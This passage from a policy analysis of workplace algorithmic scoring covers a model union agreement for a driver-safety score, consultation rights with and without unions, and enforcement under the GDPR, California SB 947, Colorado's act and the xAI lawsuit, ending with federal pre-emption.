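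| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing drivers for coaching or a rest day, both on full pay |
| Data | Hours, night shifts, speeding and braking on duty, and insured crashes; no injury reports, health data, messages or off-duty locations |
| Who sees it | The driver and two safety officers; a joint committee sees totals for each depot |
| Forbidden uses | Discipline, dismissal, pay, routes and promotion; predicting injury claims or union activity; reuse by the vendor for other customers |
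| Review date | After six months, then every year |
| Exit | The score stops after 12 months unless both sides renew; either side can suspend it for a breach; the vendor deletes the scores within 30 days |

Full pay is the most important term. If each of the 51 false alarms leads to a paid day off, the company pays for the score's mistakes and has a reason to want a better score. Unpaid days would shift that cost to the drivers, who would start hiding anything that might raise their scores.

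The two sides would probably argue most about the data. Injury reports might help to predict crashes, but drivers who knew that reporting a sore back raised their score would stop reporting it. Insured crashes are a reasonable compromise, since the company learns of most of them whether or not the driver reports them. The union might also have to concede something on discipline, because a company that discovers a driver doing twice the speed limit past a school will not agree to ignore it. The agreement could let the company act on the speeding under its normal procedure while keeping the score out of the driver's file.

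Depot managers will often guess why a driver is resting, so the list of forbidden uses has to protect her even if the reason doesn't stay secret.

At the six-month review, the committee can check whether anyone lost pay and whether drivers are reporting fewer injuries or near misses. It will be too early to judge the effect on crashes, because a fall from 20 to 16 could easily be luck. For that, the committee would need a longer period or a comparison with depots that don't use the score.

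The exit clause works only if the company's contract with the vendor matches it. A company with a three-year vendor contract will fight hard to renew a one-year agreement with its workers. In Germany, the parties should also state that the company must stop using the score when the agreement ends, because works agreements on such matters otherwise stay in effect until a new one replaces them. In California, the union should be careful about adding a waiver under section 1526.5, because the agreement protects drivers from only one score, while the waiver would remove the law's protection against every other system the company uses.

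### Workplaces without a union

About 94% of American private-sector workers don't belong to a union, and their employers can introduce a score without asking anyone. The National Labor Relations Act limits how employers can consult these workers. It forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, a rule that Congress wrote to stop companies from setting up fake unions. A staff committee that the company creates to negotiate over software could break this rule. The company can still ask individual workers what they think or run a survey. The act also protects workers who sign a petition against the software, even if they have no union.

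European law offers more to workers without a union. German workers can have a works council without one. If a platform's workers have no representatives, the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to inform them directly about new automated systems. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety. This requirement covers the delivery company's score even at a depot where nobody has joined a union, but it would be harder to apply to a score that only decides who gets training.

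Italy has a useful substitute for consent. An employer that wants equipment capable of monitoring staff remotely generally needs an agreement with workplace union representatives. If it can't get one, or there are no representatives, it must seek authorisation from the labour inspectorate. An inspector knows less than the drivers do about their routes, but can refuse permission. The rule exempts tools that employees use to do their work, and employers are likely to argue that a scanner or a phone app is such a tool.

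Job applicants everywhere have the least say over deployment. They don't know one another and can't strike, and a company's union or works council represents existing employees, who may even benefit from a hiring score that selects people like them, as the pymetrics models did. Co-determination gives German applicants some indirect help, because a works council must agree to an employer's general guidelines for selecting staff, including those drawn up with AI, but rejected applicants can't vote in works council elections.

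## Who enforces these rules, and can they be overridden?

Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order currently bars the only official who may enforce it from doing so. By the EU Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, only four of the 27 member countries had the necessary laws in place. California's SB 947 has enforcers, but its penalty is small.

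### Who finds the breach, and who has to prove it?

A cashier who loses her job may never learn that an algorithm's score contributed to the decision, so people harmed by a breach often have trouble reporting it. Enforcers differ in how they learn of breaches, what they must prove and what they can do in response. The table gives one example of each kind of enforcer.

| Enforcer | Who finds the breach | Who must prove what | Penalty |
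|---|---|---|---|
| Labour inspectorate (California's Labor Commissioner, SB 947) | Employees who complain, or the commissioner's own investigators | Once someone shows that a system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system | $500 per violation, plus court orders and possibly punitive damages |
| Privacy authority (GDPR) | Complainants, journalists or the authority's inspectors | The company must be able to demonstrate that it complied | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
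| Market regulator (AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027) | Vendors that report serious incidents, complainants or inspectors | The vendor must hand over its technical file; the regulator must show what is wrong with it | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most companies, and removal from the market |
| State attorney general (Colorado) | Complainants or the attorney general's staff | The attorney general must prove the violation, perhaps with help from a presumption | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to correct it |
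| Worker representatives (German works council) | The council itself | The council must show that the system can monitor staff and that it never agreed to it | A court order to stop, and fines of up to €10,000 for defying it |
| Private suit (Fair Credit Reporting Act) | The applicant or her lawyer | She must prove the breach, and that it was wilful if she can't show a loss | $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, plus possible punitive damages |

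The regulators that can impose the largest fines are the furthest from the workplace. A works council can threaten only small fines, but it may hear about a system before anyone uses it, and it doesn't have to prove that the system harmed anybody. Labour inspectors can visit a workplace and ask who read an algorithm's score before a worker was dismissed, but their fines are often low too. In Spain, an employer that hides its algorithm from the works council normally risks a fine of €751 to €7,500.

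A market regulator is better at checking a vendor's technical file than at finding out how an employer used the product's scores, though it can withdraw a faulty product from every customer at once. Private lawsuits don't depend on an official's budget or politics, but someone has to discover the breach first. New York City's audit law has the same weakness because it relies on complaints.

### How Italy's privacy authority policed delivery work

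In July 2021 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Foodinho is the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, and its software scored riders and gave high scorers first choice of shifts. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained the system to riders or made sure its results were accurate. Riders also had no proper way to get a person to reconsider a decision, even one that shut them out of work.

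A few weeks later the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million on similar grounds. Deliveroo's app recorded riders' locations every 12 seconds, and the company kept their routes for six months. In both cases the Garante also applied Italy's rule on remote monitoring, so a privacy authority was enforcing labour law.

In October 2022 a Glovo rider died in a road accident in Florence, and the company then messaged him that it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The Garante read about this in the press and opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million for misusing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that riders could not properly contest automated decisions, so the first fine had evidently not fixed that problem.

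The second fine works out at about €143 per rider, and it went to the state. It came two years after the accident, which was faster than the Dutch case against Uber, which took six years from complaint to fine. But the riders didn't have to prove anything, and the Garante could order changes that covered all of them.

The Platform Work Directive builds on this approach by making privacy authorities responsible for enforcing its rules on automated systems where data protection is involved. They can impose fines as high as the GDPR's. Courts must be able to order a platform to hand over evidence, and workers' representatives can bring proceedings on a courier's behalf if she agrees.

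### Four countries out of 27

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver described in the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had earlier counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

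Some large countries were far behind. Germany's upper house had to ask the government to present a draft before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Unions fear that some governments will weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska's EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. It can open formal proceedings against the 23 late countries and eventually ask the EU's Court of Justice to fine them. An opinion piece by the Polish news site Interia, *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), warns that Poland risks severe penalties. But these cases usually take years, and any fines don't go to the couriers.

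Article 7 of the directive forbids platforms from predicting which of their couriers will join a union, but it doesn't bind a platform in Warsaw until Poland writes it into national law. A Polish court must interpret existing Polish law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, which won't help much if no Polish law mentions such predictions. A courier could sue the Polish state for any loss that its delay caused her, but the harm of being profiled would be hard to quantify. For now her best protection is probably the GDPR, which limits the use of data about union membership but doesn't specifically ban predictions about who will join a union.

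She also has to wait for a change in the burden of proof. The blog post *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a courier is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Consultation rights depend on employment status, so the delay may also deny her colleagues a say over the software.

### What a violation costs in California

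Section 1526.1 of SB 947 lets the Labor Commissioner investigate an employer, issue a citation or go to court. Public prosecutors, such as the attorney general and district attorneys, can sue too. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

In the earlier example, software flagged Dana, a cashier, for refunds without receipts. Suppose the retailer dismisses her because of the flag, without asking anyone to corroborate it or sending her notice. She suspects that software was involved and complains. The commissioner must show that the retailer used an automated system to make the decision. An investigator with access to the retailer's records can do this much more easily than Dana could. The retailer must then prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. If it has no record of a review, it will probably lose.

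This shift in the burden of proof covers only the rules on human review and on using unreliable output. It doesn't apply to the law's bans on inferring protected status and on predicting and punishing the use of legal rights. An investigator who suspects that a warehouse cut a worker's hours because software predicted she would report a safety violation would have to prove both the prediction and its link to the cut, which are the facts an employer can most easily hide.

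The retailer would owe $1,000 for Dana's dismissal if the missing review and the missing notice count as separate violations, which the law doesn't specify. Suppose a proper review takes an hour and costs $60. An employer that cares only about money would skip it if the chance of paying the $500 penalty is below 12% (60/500). But a two-minute look at the refund log costs about $2, so skipping that saves money only if the chance is below 0.4%. The penalty is therefore large enough to get most employers to do a cursory review, but probably too small to get them to do one that catches mistakes. The total could still be serious for a big employer. One violation for each of 35,000 workers, the number in the second Foodinho case, would cost $17.5 million.

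Other remedies may matter more than the penalty. The commissioner can order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation, which might keep a worker in her job. The commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal costs. The text carelessly lists punitive damages as a kind of injunction, so judges will have to work out when those damages are available.

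Contrary to some summaries, SB 947 doesn't itself let workers sue. Dana may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many Labor Code penalties. The affected employees share 35% of the money. SB 947 is part of the Labor Code and doesn't exclude such suits, so they are probably possible. Dana's share of a $1,000 penalty would be small, but a lawyer could combine her claim with those of other cashiers.

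### Colorado's single enforcer

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules and workers' rights in the state's new act, and violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review. That is 40 times California's penalty. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, he must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix it before suing, so most employers can avoid a fine the first time. He can sue without notice if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

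A correction period suits paperwork errors better than violations that affect individual decisions. A small firm that used the wrong notice can replace it within a week, and nobody gains much from a lawsuit. But an employer that never told a rejected applicant about her right to a human review can correct the violation by telling her 60 days later, when someone else has the job. The attorney general could treat such a violation as impossible to correct, and how he uses that power will largely determine how strict the law is.

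The legislature gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post. Each January from 2028, he must report how many suits he has filed and how many correction periods he has offered. But the clause that contains both the correction period and the reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports.

Workers can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the Colorado General Assembly stated in the act that complying with it is no defence to such a claim. They can't sue over a missing notice or a refused review.

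Colorado's act applies only if a system's output materially influenced a decision. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would make this easier to prove. They would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that a manager had independently reviewed substantial other information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

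Crenshaw is right that agreement between a reviewer and a tool proves little. If the tool is correct nine times out of ten, a perfect reviewer will agree with it nine times out of ten. But the employer, unlike the applicant, knows what its manager read. A presumption that the employer can overturn with a good record of the review therefore seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof, provided that employers know in advance which records to keep.

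### Is enforcement in Colorado suspended?

The attorney general believes these rules can be overridden. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's original AI act. It argued that the act violated free speech, due process and equal protection and interfered with trade between states, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. This was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

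Colorado was already preparing to replace the act, so the parties asked the court to wait. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the attorney general from enforcing the original act or any replacement passed in the same session, and from opening investigations under either. This pause covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the pause was still in place in October.

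Suppose that Colorado adopts its rules on 20 December 2026. xAI would then have until 17 January 2027 to file. If the judge ruled against xAI on 15 April, the pause would end on 29 April. An employer that ignored the act in February would never face a penalty for it, because the order bars enforcement against violations that happen during the pause, even after the pause ends. The duties legally apply from 1 January, but nobody could enforce the disclosure rules until 29 April.

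The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describes the attorney general's promise not to enforce the act as applying to xAI. The court's order has no such limit, which better supports the reading in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) that enforcement is paused for everyone. Such a pause was possible because only the attorney general can enforce the act. If workers could sue over a missing notice, an agreement between xAI and the attorney general would not have stopped them.

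xAI's case may be weaker against the new act. The Justice Department had argued that the original compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado has since dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of that argument. xAI can still claim that the disclosure rules compel speech.

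xAI has already lost an early ruling on a similar point in California, where it challenged a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge found in March that the company had not shown it was likely to win. A Minnesota court also refused to block a ban on software that creates fake nude images, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes that decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing, so we can infer little from it about Colorado.

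### What the President can and can't override

Pre-emption is the power of federal law to displace state law. Congress can pre-empt state rules by statute, and federal agencies can do so within the powers Congress has given them. An executive order can't, because it directs federal officials and doesn't bind state governments or private employers. A California retailer that ignored SB 947 because of the December 2025 order could not use the order as a defence.

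But the order can still hinder states that regulate AI. Its stated aim, quoted by Baker McKenzie, is a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considers too burdensome. It also tried to make some federal broadband money depend on whether a state has such laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consider steps that could override them. Courts may reject any of these measures if an agency goes beyond what Congress has authorised.

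Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar provision to a defence bill failed that December. The White House published a framework for legislation in March 2026, but by early December Congress had not passed a law that overrides the states. The administration has kept trying by other means. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) described a July proposal that singled out Colorado's original act, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

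Older federal law may be a greater threat to some rules. Under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision, states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits. If a state banned private employers from forecasting union support, an employer could argue that only the National Labor Relations Board may police interference with organising. The state could answer that its law protects privacy. A ban would be easier to defend for farm workers and the state's own employees, because the federal act doesn't cover them. SB 947's clause on legal rights could face the same challenge if applied to the right to join a union, but the rest of the law would survive because the legislature made its provisions severable.

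### One national rule?

The business case starts with the cost of complying with several different laws. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's act with California's privacy rules, which take effect on the same day. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's act covers employers of any size, including non-profits. California requires the details in the notice before use, while Colorado requires most of them only after a decision has gone against someone. A retailer with shops in both states needs two sets of notices and two tests for which tools are covered. SB 947 adds a third set in July.

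Colorado's final rules are due by the day the act takes effect, so an employer may have only days to read them before it must comply. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replies that this promise isn't binding and that Weiser gave no examples. The promise is also less reliable because Weiser has served the maximum of two consecutive terms and leaves office in January. The Chamber wants the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules appear or, failing that, to be phased in. It also wants the state to publish an estimate of the costs.

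The request for more time is the stronger part of the case. An employer can't train reviewers to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet, and rushed compliance tends to produce form letters. But starting the duties 12 months after the rules are final would give the state little reason to finish them quickly and give businesses some reason to prolong the argument. A fixed date for the rules and a fixed gap before the duties start would be better. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want the rules to be stronger.

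States reply that there is no national rule to take the place of theirs. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposed ten-year ban, arguing that it would remove existing protections without offering new ones. They also argue that states can respond faster than Congress when a new technology causes harm. Colorado's record partly supports this. The state replaced its first act after two years, but before any worker had benefited from the act.

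A national rule can leave stricter state laws in place. Federal minimum-wage law, for example, sets a floor, and about 30 states require more. A federal floor for automated decisions would protect workers in states without their own rules, but it wouldn't give employers the uniformity they want, because California could still go further. Only a ceiling on state rules would do that, and a low one would remove requirements such as SB 947's duty to corroborate a dismissal.

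The EU's AI Act sets one group of product requirements for vendors across the Union, but Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The United States could similarly set one national standard for vendors' documentation and testing, since they sell the same software everywhere, and let states decide what an employer may do with a score. The national standard would address the Chamber's complaint about tracing data through many suppliers, but a retailer would still have to learn the dismissal rules of each state where it has shops, as it does now.
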